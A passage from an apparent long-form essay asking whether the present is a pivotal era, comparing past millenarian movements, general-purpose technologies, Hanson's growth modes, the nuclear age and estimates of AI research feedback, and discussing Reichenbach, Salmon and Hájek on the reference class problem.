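| At least one sect | 20 | 1 in 22 (about 5%) |
| Leading figures | 4 | 1 in 6 (about 17%) |
| Most informed people | 1 | 1 in 3 (about 33%) |

The present has to meet the same standard as the past to count as an era that believed itself pivotal. It is unfair to compare a few thousand Anabaptists with the heads of today's largest companies and conclude that such beliefs are always wrong, or to dismiss every past sect as unrepresentative and then count a small group of worried researchers today. If the standard is what most informed people think, the present may not belong in the class at all.

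The estimate depends as much on the grounds for each era's belief as on the number of eras counted. If the six cases above were the whole reference class and all six beliefs were false, the estimate would be 1 in 8. Three of the six rested on revelation. Someone who thinks the record of revelation is no guide to the reliability of other kinds of evidence will drop those three, which raises the estimate to 1 in 5. Someone who also insists on measured evidence, and doesn't think Marx's data supported his prediction, has no cases left. The rule then gives 1 in 2, which is just its starting value before any cases are counted.

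A sceptic can object that each of these steps removes failures, which is a fair complaint if the believer chose the criteria after seeing the results. But we would exclude the Millerites even if they had happened to be right, because their method had nothing to do with how the world works. The Marxist case is harder to exclude. Educated people with a large body of evidence and a causal theory convinced themselves that they lived at the decisive moment, and what they predicted hasn't happened.

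The failures are also less independent than they appear in a simple count. The English millenarians and the Millerites both relied on Daniel and Revelation, which they assumed contained a timetable of world history. If that assumption is wrong, every calculation based on it fails, so ten such failures are closer to one failure of a method than to ten separate tests of human judgement. The same applies when a group's predicted date passes and it announces another.

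The surviving record also distorts the count by making alarm about the future look more common than it was. A prophet who announces the end of the world attracts pamphlets, sermons and perhaps a trial, while somebody who expects the next century to resemble the last has no reason to write that down.

Censorship distorts the record in the other direction. Henry VIII, Edward VI and Elizabeth I all banned religious and political prophecy, and people who ignored such bans could face life in prison. Crome says that the church authorities of the 1630s discouraged apocalyptic commentary, and that London presses published much more of it after censorship collapsed in the early 1640s. Some of the apparent surge in belief therefore came from the increase in publishing. Nobody knows which distortion is larger, and the answer probably varies by century.

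Leaders who say the moment is decisive may not believe it. Shulman pointed out that propaganda has frequently exaggerated smaller matters, such as how long a new dynasty would last, and that outside observers didn't necessarily believe it. Li Si wanted a war and Cromwell wanted a cooperative assembly, so what they said is good evidence of what they thought would persuade people, but weaker evidence of what they privately expected.

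### Who says so now

Several heads of AI companies have said that this period is decisive. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that the "takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. The next month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the rest of the decade the likely "decisive period" for determining which path the technology would take. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage that would test it as a species. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors predicted in April 2025 that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution did.

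These statements differ in scope. Zuckerberg's is about the path of one technology, and Kokotajlo's comparison with the industrial revolution could be true of a transformative time that wasn't the most influential ever. Nick Bostrom went further and made a claim about the whole future. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote, in a passage that MacAskill quotes, that controlling superintelligence is "probably the last challenge we will ever face".

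Informed opinion is divided on whether the present is pivotal. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Someone who gives such an outcome a 10% chance may well think the period pivotal, but AI Impacts didn't ask about that. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in April 2025 that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and will change society over decades. So the present clearly meets the "leading figures" standard, but it is doubtful whether it meets the stricter one.

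### Is the belief millenarian?

Many critics say that expectations about AI are a new version of an old religious belief. Both hold that a single event will soon divide history in two and lead to either paradise or destruction, and that a small group understands this while most people carry on as normal. Shulman noted that Wikipedia's page on millenarianism lists almost entirely religious cults, but also includes belief in an AI intelligence explosion.

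Some of today's hopes for AI closely repeat those of Enlightenment writers, who hoped that machines would free everyone from toil and that medicine would conquer disease and even death. Some critics argue that warnings about climate change are more credible than claims about AI because the climate warnings don't follow the religious pattern.

The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, because it suggests that people might find the belief attractive whether or not it is true. Someone who feels powerless may like the idea that the present order is about to end, and someone who works on AI may like to think that the work matters more than anything else in history.

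Wishful thinking may be a necessary part of the explanation, but it can't be the whole of it. Most people in the past were poor and badly governed, so a promise that the world would soon be put right should have appealed to nearly all of them. Yet millenarians were a minority almost everywhere.

Simon thinks that expectations about AI, nuclear war and climate change are of a new kind. Enlightenment thinkers expected history to fulfil a potential that humans already had. Since the Second World War, people in the West have increasingly expected changes that don't develop out of anything earlier. In these changes, humanity passes a point of no return through its own activity and loses control of its condition. On this account, the comparison with older hopes of paradise is incomplete, because many people who expect such a change dread it and can describe how humans would cause it.

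This reply has limits. Simon mainly contrasts these expectations with the Enlightenment idea of progress, and a single event after which nothing is the same looks rather like the Last Judgement. He also says explicitly that it doesn't matter to his argument whether any of these events will happen, so the expectations could be new in kind and still be wrong.

Koselleck's contrast between Luther and Robespierre is more useful. Luther thought time was speeding up because God was bringing the end nearer. Robespierre told the French in 1793 that it was their duty to speed up the revolution. Expectations about AI are closer to Robespierre's because they concern what people will do and what they could do differently, so they fit the definition of a pivotal era much better than the Millerites' expectations did. This doesn't make them more likely to be true, since the golden future Robespierre expected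 didn't arrive either.

Intelligence and care with numbers don't set today's believers apart from earlier ones. Mede had both, and so did John Napier, the inventor of logarithms, who tried to be mathematically accurate in his 1593 study of Revelation. Their arithmetic was fine, but they applied it to a text that contains no information about the dates of future events. The AI forecasters apply theirs to measurements of what machines can do, which at least concern the right subject. Their argument is weak where they move from those measurements to a claim about the whole future of humanity, for which nobody has any data.

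According to Shulman, the religious record is relevant if whatever produced religious cults also produces the belief in an AI-driven boom, and much less relevant if the belief comes from ordinary scholarly argument. Either can be true, depending on the person. A commenter on the 2019 post wrote that the Baha'i Faith, a religion that began in nineteenth-century Persia, teaches something very close to the hinge of history hypothesis. Its followers presumably don't believe this because of trends in computing. An economist who expects faster growth because machines may soon do most research reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Counting the two as examples of one belief would mean ignoring those reasons.

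We can test how forecasters respond to a failed prediction without knowing their motives. The Millerites learned on 23 October 1844 that their calculation was wrong, and some of them reinterpreted it. Many forecasts about AI also have dates, several of them before 2030. If those dates pass without much happening and the forecasters keep moving them without changing their methods, the comparison with the Millerites will be much stronger.

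## Counting only eras that faced a transformative technology

Most people who call the present pivotal give a technology as the reason, so they could compare the present with earlier eras that faced a powerful new technology. This class includes the first farmers but leaves out the Millerites, whose alarm came from the Book of Daniel.

This class selects eras by the supposed cause of their importance, not by whether people at the time thought them important. If Alice's insurer knew that she smoked, it would learn more from the records of other smokers than from those of people who expected to die soon. An era can belong to this class even if nobody raised an alarm, so today's alarm can still count as evidence.

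But "transformative technology" can mean a technology that people use throughout the economy, one that makes the world economy grow faster, or one that could end civilisation or permanently set its course. Each meaning gives a different list with a different success rate, and people have placed AI on all three lists.

### General-purpose technologies

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar define a general-purpose technology as a single, recognisable technology that starts with a lot of room for improvement and ends up in wide use across the economy. It must also have many different uses and many spillovers, which are effects on people and industries beyond its first adopters. They found 24 examples, including some ways of organising work.

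| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Prehistory and antiquity | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to the 16th century | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railways, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | Car, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
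| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

Nearly all of these changed how people lived, but far fewer changed the long-run growth of the world economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology had much visible effect on the figures, even though jet airliners and computers spread in those decades. He finds only two large accelerations in growth since humans appeared, which came with farming and industry.

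If we credit one technology with each acceleration, 2 of the 24 general-purpose technologies caused one. The rule of succession then gives the next such technology a 3/26 chance, or about 12%, of causing another.

Crediting each era's transformation to a single technology is artificial, though. Early farmers domesticated both plants and animals, and the industrial revolution involved factories as well as steam. Mark Muro and Scott Andes (2015) report that the steam engine raised labour productivity by about 0.34% a year, while information technology raised it by 0.6% a year between 1995 and 2005. If steam changed the course of world growth and information technology didn't, other developments must have contributed much of the change that came with steam.

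| How we count | Successes | Cases | Estimate for the next technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technology per acceleration | 2 | 24 | 12% |
| Plants, animals, steam and factories all count | 4 | 24 | 19% |
| Leave out the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too recent to judge | 2 | 21 | 13% |
| Add 24 technologies that once looked just as promising | 2 | 48 | 6% |

I made up the number of disappointments in the last row, because nobody has a proper list of them. Lipsey and his co-authors require wide use, so a technology that people greeted with excitement and then mostly ignored can't qualify. But when a technology is new, people don't know whether it will be widely used. Economists can disagree even afterwards about which technologies qualify. Vernon Ruttan, who studied how military spending shaped technology, counted nuclear energy and the space industries as general-purpose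 technologies, and neither is among the 24.

AI has a good claim to be on the list. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives three criteria (use across many industries, continuous improvement and strong complementarities with other innovations) and concludes that AI meets all of them. But most technologies on the list left the growth rate roughly unchanged.

Growth can also change in an era that isn't pivotal. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, so the change probably didn't depend on anybody's decision. The 12% is therefore the chance that a new technology will transform the economy, not the chance that it will make its era pivotal.

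### Changes in the speed of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to fit a simple model to two million years of world output. He had only 54 data points, mostly from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had estimated early output from population by assuming that people lived close to subsistence. A single accelerating curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinite output in 2004, while a model with three periods, each with its own constant doubling time, had an average error of 1.7%.

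| Way of life | Doubling time in the 1998 paper | Doubling time in the later article |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

The two figures for industry differ because 15 years is the doubling time we observe, while 6.3 years is what the model predicts once the slow transition from farming is complete.

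Hanson then asked what another change of similar size would do. In the paper, he calculated that the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the article, he expected growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold, with a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing the article's current doubling time of 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks, so his range fits the paper's doubling time of 6.3 years better. He claimed little certainty for any of this, and wrote in the abstract of a later version that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

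These accelerations are an obviously flawed reference class because an era gets onto the list only if growth sped up, so every era on it is a success. Given two successes out of two, the rule of succession gives the next case a 75% chance of success, but we can apply this to the present only if we already know that the present belongs on the list. Using the list to estimate the present's chance is like estimating a new company's chance of success from a list of the world's largest companies. The list does provide some evidence of how big the change might be if there is one.

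We can avoid the flaw by also counting the periods in which growth didn't change. According to Hanson, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times under industry by 2008. One more doubling since then makes 27, two of which contained a transition. The rule of succession gives a 3/29 (about 10%) chance that the next doubling will contain a transition, and about a 40% chance that at least one of the next five will. At 15 years each, five doublings take us to about 2100.

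Counting centuries instead gives two transitions in about 20,000 centuries, and a chance of only 1 in 6,700 of another this century. One reason to count doublings is that a larger economy may have more chances to discover a faster way of growing. That is plausible, and Hanson suggests a similar model, but two transitions are too few to really test it. He used the lengths of earlier periods to estimate when the next transition was due. Depending on the model and the period, his estimate was 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066 or 2162. The first three dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

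Economic history may not divide into distinct periods. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the record could reflect either separate modes of growth or continuous acceleration. If growth accelerated continuously, there are no separate transitions to count, and the question is whether the long acceleration, which seems to have stopped in the twentieth century, will resume.

People can also disagree about which changes are large enough to count. *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future*, a 2013 discussion post, treated the development of agriculture as the standard for a critical moment in history and left out the industrial revolution. A commenter objected that the world has about 20 times as many people as in Roman times, each about 20 times richer, so total wealth has grown about 400-fold, and that any definition of fundamental change that ignored this was gerrymandered. The post's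 author replied that human experience had hardly changed, that the commenter's measures seemed gerrymandered too, and that they were playing "reference class tennis". Another participant thought the intelligence explosion had already happened, with the invention of writing.

The commenter is plainly right if the subject is economic growth. But the exchange shows that when people select a class by outcome, they can easily change the number of successes in it by choosing a different outcome.

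### Technologies that could end civilisation

People who worry about extinction or lock-in need a class of technologies that could cause either. Nuclear weapons are the clearest past example, and may be the only one old enough to study.

People recognised at the time that nuclear weapons were a transformative technology. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, organised a petition in July 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The signatories warned of "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". In 1946 Albert Einstein wrote that the atom had changed everything except how people think, and that the world was drifting towards catastrophe. In 1955 Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

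Some people made bolder predictions. Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with either the extinction of human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years.

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and has fallen to about 12,000. Snow was wrong, and so was Russell in 1951, since none of Russell's three outcomes had happened by 2000. But the manifesto warned about what would follow a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. So the same people, writing about the same weapons within a few years of each other, gave both a false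 alarm and a warning that we still can't evaluate.

Eighty-one years without nuclear war are some evidence about the danger. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for all 81 years would have been under 2%. At 1% a year it would have been about 44%, and at 0.1% about 92%. So we can be fairly confident that the danger wasn't as high as 5% a year, but the record favours 0.1% over 1% by a Bayes factor of only about 2. That difference matters a lot for the future, because a 1% chance each year adds up to about 63% over a century.

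Survival bias is a smaller problem for nuclear war than for extinction. Most nuclear wars would leave people alive to study them, so we could have found ourselves in a world where one had happened. It is unclear how much of the long-run future such a war would determine. Researchers still disagree about how severely the smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and damage harvests, and about whether civilisation would recover.

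Nuclear weapons also nearly led to the other danger, lock-in. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had them. Russell thought the West should use this advantage to press the Soviet Union to accept international control, under threat of war if necessary. American leaders chose not to. A world government set up in 1948 might have lasted for centuries or fallen apart within a decade.

With the nuclear era as the only case, the rule of succession gives the next such technology a 1 in 3 chance of making its era pivotal if the nuclear era wasn't pivotal, and 2 in 3 if it was. Both figures are close to the rule's starting value of 1 in 2, so the nuclear case is almost worthless as a frequency, though its details are valuable.

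### Did people notice at the time?

Several leading economists studied the British economy during the industrial revolution, and most of them expected growth to end. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that a country would eventually acquire all the wealth its soil, climate and situation allowed. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outrun food. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that, as farmers had to use worse land, profits would fall until investment stopped. In 1848, when Britain already had thousands of miles of railway, John Stuart Mill still expected a "stationary state", though he was unusual in welcoming it. British income per head has grown more than tenfold since 1800.

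They did notice machines. Ricardo added a chapter about them in 1821, and Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who collected statistics, wrote in 1814 that he was astonished by the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years. But Colquhoun was admiring what had already happened. A person could see that British industry was doing extremely well without realising that sustained growth had begun and would spread to most of the world. In 1845, several decades after the industrial revolution had started, Friedrich Engels wrote that people were "only now beginning" to recognise its historical importance.

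The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that the classical economists reasoned soundly about an economy that got most of its food, fuel and raw materials from the land. They failed to see that coal was removing the limit that land set on growth. The evidence was also much weaker than it looks now. On modern estimates, British income per head grew by perhaps 0.5% a year or less in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, and at 0.5% it takes about 140 years to double. Nobody calculated national income regularly, so nobody could have seen growth speed up. In Hanson's preferred model, industry's contribution to the world economy doesn't overtake that of the older mode of growth until 2020.

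People have made the opposite mistake with other technologies. When engineers completed the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that old prejudices and hostilities could no longer exist. The cable failed within weeks, and the American Civil War began in 1861. Nuclear power is a clearer case, because the enthusiasts included the people who knew most about it. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, hoped that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Nuclear power is useful, but it supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity.

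Such cases are common. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson, cited in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026), argues that people have a very poor record of predicting the future of technology. That record includes the classical economists, so it is a reason for doubt in both directions.

Suppose informed people mistakenly announced a turning point for 8 of the 22 general-purpose technologies that didn't change world growth, a false-alarm rate of about 36%, and missed both of the technologies that did. The rule of succession then gives a 25% chance that people would notice the next technology that changes growth. The Bayes factor is 25/36, or about 0.7, so an alarm would be slight evidence against a change in growth and would lower the estimate from 12% to about 8%.

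I wouldn't put much weight on this result. The 8 is invented, and the 25% rests on two cases in which people had almost none of the tools they needed to notice a transformation. The first farmers had no writing, and Ricardo had no growth statistics. Economists today have those statistics and know about the industrial revolution, so they are much more likely to notice another one, though they may also be more likely to imagine one.

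### Which kind of technology is AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, but not an unimportant one. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electricity, because they first had to rearrange their factories around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, however fast the methods improve.

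Their later work develops the same idea. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they said they would expand the essay into a book. In February 2026 they published a paper on the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it, and their newsletter carried an article arguing that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. If AI agents can do a task but sometimes fail without warning, employers will have good reason to adopt them slowly.

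The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is strong as an account of how technologies spread, but it is less helpful for choosing a reference class. The essay rejects "fast takeoff" scenarios and gives this as the reason for not envisioning a world further ahead. Someone who thinks AI will rapidly improve itself disagrees with the essay about fast takeoff.

A technology can spread slowly and still change world growth. The industrial revolution took more than a century to reach most countries. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan's comments as predicting that AI systems will gradually, over a few decades, become able to substitute for humans in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. If this interpretation is right, the two sides disagree more about speed and danger than about whether AI will transform the economy.

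*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be correct, but MacAskill suspects people on the other side of bias too, and we can learn little about AI from either suspicion. The rebuttal's author has agreed that it overlaps heavily with an earlier reply by the blogger Scott Alexander.

A better argument against the comparison with electricity is that electricity can't do research. Printing and computers helped researchers, but people still had to come up with the ideas and test them. If AI could do both, it could take over the job of improving itself, which none of the 24 general-purpose technologies could do.

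Feedback alone isn't new, however. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more steam engines. Engineers use computers to design faster chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably feed back into their own progress. But in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the effect has been too weak to keep progress steady without ever more research. So AI would differ from earlier technologies if its feedback were much stronger, which we can try to measure.

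### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if AI companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Better AI would still speed up research on algorithms, and better algorithms would improve AI again. If this feedback is strong enough, progress keeps getting faster, which they call self-sustaining acceleration; otherwise, it gradually slows.

The strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers. Each of them gives the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%:

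(algorithms from research effort) × (research effort from AI capability) × (AI capability from algorithms) > 1

They put the first number at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The last number is about 6.5 on a scale based on that index. The middle number therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

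Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, the gain would have to be more than ninefold.

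The authors think that even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Coding can also speed up much more than research as a whole, because research needs other things besides labour.

On this evidence, AI research isn't yet accelerating by itself, but the 9% figure makes the margin look safer than it is. It is an average over more than a year, and the authors believe the rate has been rising. If the first eight points had made no difference to research and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

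The threshold is uncertain too. The authors assume that the efficiency of algorithms triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold increase by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI. If we use his figure and change nothing else, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

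Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful for AI research. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. The models it released in 2025 did better about 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that humans were still involved but that design cycles were getting shorter. This evidence suggests that research is getting faster, but not that it would keep accelerating without more people and chips.

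Shortages of computing power or data could also weaken the feedback. Many improvements to algorithms may help only with larger training runs, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Good training data may run out. Local opposition can also block data centres, and at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, which they think is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at everything else. AI's development would then have no close precedent, but its effect on the economy might still resemble that of electricity. To change world growth as farming and industry did, AI would have to take over a large share of human work.

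Economists disagree about what would happen if it did. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, standard models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very effectively for workers. Today a company that buys more machines also needs more people to run them. If AI could do that work, more machines would produce more output, which would pay for still more machines.

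Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth are very sensitive to one assumption. Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to the power α, and people invest a fixed share of that output. If α is 0.9, the growth rate falls by about a fifth each time capital grows tenfold. If α is 1.1, it rises by about a quarter. A small difference in α, which nobody can measure in advance, therefore determines whether growth stagnates or explodes. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of explosive growth, but it is equally a reason to distrust confident forecasts that growth will stay at 3% a year, which in this model requires α to be exactly 1.

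How fast AI improves doesn't determine whether it belongs in the same reference class as nuclear weapons, because a technology's safety can depend more on whether people can control it than on how fast it improves. The two cases are similar in that some of the people who built each technology were among the first to warn about it. But AI might design better versions of itself, which a bomb can't do, and private companies have built the leading AI systems, while governments owned every nuclear weapon from the start.

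If AI research begins to accelerate by itself, most people may not notice at first. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, describes how AI might improve dramatically while pundits complain that automated research has produced only more empty promises. Economists who watched only the growth figures would then be in much the same position as Ricardo, who could not see the change in the numbers available to him. AI companies have better numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI.

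## Rules for choosing a reference class, applied to the three candidates

The three classes give different frequencies, and the present plausibly belongs to all of them. Philosophers of probability have proposed rules for such cases. Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His student Wesley Salmon wanted a class that no relevant factor divides further. Another approach is to choose the class by what causes the outcome.

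### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

An insurer who follows Reichenbach keeps narrowing Alice's reference class, first by age, then by illness, then by weight, until too few customers remain to estimate a death rate reliably.

With eras, we run out of cases much sooner. In the table below, a success is a pivotal era in every row except the one for general-purpose technologies, where it is a technology that changed world growth. The other rows assume, for illustration, that no past era was pivotal. Like the rule of succession, the ranges assume that every rate is equally likely before any cases are counted.

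| Class | Cases | Successes | Estimate | Range with a 95% chance of containing the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past centuries | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.001% to 0.12% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 2 | 12% | 3% to 26% |
| Six eras that thought themselves pivotal | 6 | 0 | 13% | 0.4% to 41% |
| The three of those that didn't rely on revelation | 3 | 0 | 20% | 0.6% to 60% |
| Technologies that could end civilisation | 1 | 0 | 33% | 1% to 84% |
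| Technologies that could take over their own improvement | 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |

The present resembles the nuclear era more than it resembles a typical Stone Age century, but the nuclear era is a single case, which leaves a range from 1% to 84%. The range for all centuries is very narrow only because the table is based on the assumptions that we know how each of them turned out and that ours is no different.

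The list of 24 technologies is probably the narrowest class with tolerable statistics, since economists can check, for most of them, whether they changed world growth. So Reichenbach's rule favours the technology class, but only for the question of whether AI will change growth. No class has reliable statistics on whether an era is pivotal, not even one of three thousand centuries, because nobody knows which past eras were pivotal.

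The rule also doesn't settle which class to use when two narrow classes overlap. Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if the reference class is all spectators, 10% if it is former Boy Scouts, and 33% if it is Canadians.

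(As it happens, these numbers settle the matter. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make 11 people who paid, but only 10 did, so someone who is both must have paid, and that can only be Alfred. The puzzle works if 20 people paid, which changes the 99% to 98%.)

The present is in much the same position as Alfred. Some past eras thought themselves pivotal and some faced a transformative technology, but the clearest example of an era that did both is the one that began in 1945. We can either use the two broader classes, which overlap but give different estimates, or the class of eras that did both, which has about one member.

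### A class that nothing relevant divides

Suppose 5% of an insurer's 60-year-old customers die within a year, but the figure is 9% for smokers and 3% for everyone else. The insurer should divide the class by smoking status. If customers born on a Tuesday also die at a rate of 5%, dividing by day of birth only leaves fewer people in each group. Salmon called a class *homogeneous* if no further division changes the probability of the outcome, and his rule was to use the widest homogeneous class. Unlike Reichenbach, he would narrow a class only if doing so changed the probability.

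The class of all past generations fails this test. Both growth accelerations that Hanson identified, farming and industry, began within roughly the last 4% of our species' history. If every century had been equally likely to contain one, the chance of both falling in that period would have been about 1 in 600. The power to destroy humanity divides the class too, since no generation before 1945 had it.

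The eras that thought themselves pivotal probably aren't homogeneous either. Most people would expect a belief based on evidence to be right more often than one based on prophecy. But if all six beliefs in our list were false, the success rate is zero in both groups, and the record contains no evidence that the division matters.

The 24 technologies pose the opposite problem, because almost any division seems to matter. There are more than 8 million ways to divide them into two groups, and with two successes among them, the success rate differs between the groups in about 92% of those divisions. Most are absurd, such as a division by the length of the technologies' names, but some sound sensible. For example, domesticated plants and the steam engine both gave people much more energy to use, which might explain why they changed world growth. But 24 technologies form only 276 pairs, so someone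 who tries a few hundred features will probably find one that, by luck, picks out exactly the two successes.

Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify Salmon's full requirement with a finite amount of data, because it covers every possible division. Salmon also described a weaker version, which requires only that we don't know of any relevant division. This is easier to satisfy, but it makes the right class depend on what a person knows. All generations could form one homogeneous class for somebody who had never heard of nuclear weapons or economic growth, but not for somebody who had.

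Salmon's rule is therefore more useful for rejecting classes than for choosing one. It rules out the widest class for anybody who knows some history, but it doesn't determine which narrower class to use.

### Choosing by causes

Some factors matter only because they stand in for others. Roth and Tolbert describe how a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington mistook the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the club, for an attendant. She ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black, and few of the members were. But every attendant wore a uniform, so anyone who looked at Franklin's clothes had no reason to consider the racial proportions.

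Similarly, if we knew how dangerous an era's technology was, it might not matter whether people at the time thought their era pivotal. The belief is mostly a sign of importance rather than a cause of it, and a useful sign can stop working when circumstances change. A falling barometer usually means bad weather at sea level, but it also falls in sunshine if you carry it up a mountain, which you can foresee only if you know that air pressure drops with height. People today can publish their fears far more easily than people in 1400 could, so the number of recorded alarms may have risen even if the danger hasn't.

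Choosing by causes therefore favours the technology class over the class of eras that people at the time thought were pivotal. Beliefs are still somewhat relevant, because they can have effects of their own. John Adams and his colleagues, for example, presumably took more care over their institutions because they expected them to last for thousands of years.

*The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the reference class problem by restating one theory of probability in terms of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality, which uses a diagram of which factors directly influence which others. If the diagram is right, it shows which facts about a case still matter once we know the others. Doctors can draw a reasonable diagram for heart disease because they have studied millions of patients and can run experiments.

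People who worry about extinction, people who worry about lock-in and people who study growth would each draw a different diagram for eras, and so choose different past ones. Roth and Tolbert accept that a theory of how the world works can help justify a reference class, but add that one must ultimately check the theory against data. Here, that would require a list of eras known to have been pivotal.

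Of the three rules, this one comes closest to giving the right kind of reason, since it explains why we ignore Alice's day of birth and ask about her heart. But it isn't a neutral starting point for sceptics and believers, because they must first agree on a theory of what makes an era pivotal.

### Hájek on interpretations of probability

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that we can't avoid the problem by giving up Reichenbach's view that probabilities are frequencies, because other interpretations of probability have it too. On the classical interpretation, for example, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so we have to decide what counts as a case. MacAskill's uniform prior has this difficulty, since it changes if we count centuries instead of people.

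On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, and we have to choose the evidence. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and we can describe a set-up in many ways. Our world is both "a world with nuclear weapons" and "a world with nuclear weapons and a hotline between the leaders", and set-ups described in these two ways may have different tendencies.

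Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief, can avoid the reference class problem by requiring only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. Someone can then be 20% sure that the present is pivotal without mentioning any class, but 0.001% and 99% are just as acceptable. If we also require beliefs to match known frequencies, we have to decide which frequencies. Hájek calls the versions that avoid the problem "no-theory theories" because they don't explain why probability should guide what we believe and do.

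Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. He thinks probability always relates an outcome to a condition. Asking for the unconditional probability that Alice dies this year is like asking how far away Paris is without saying from where.

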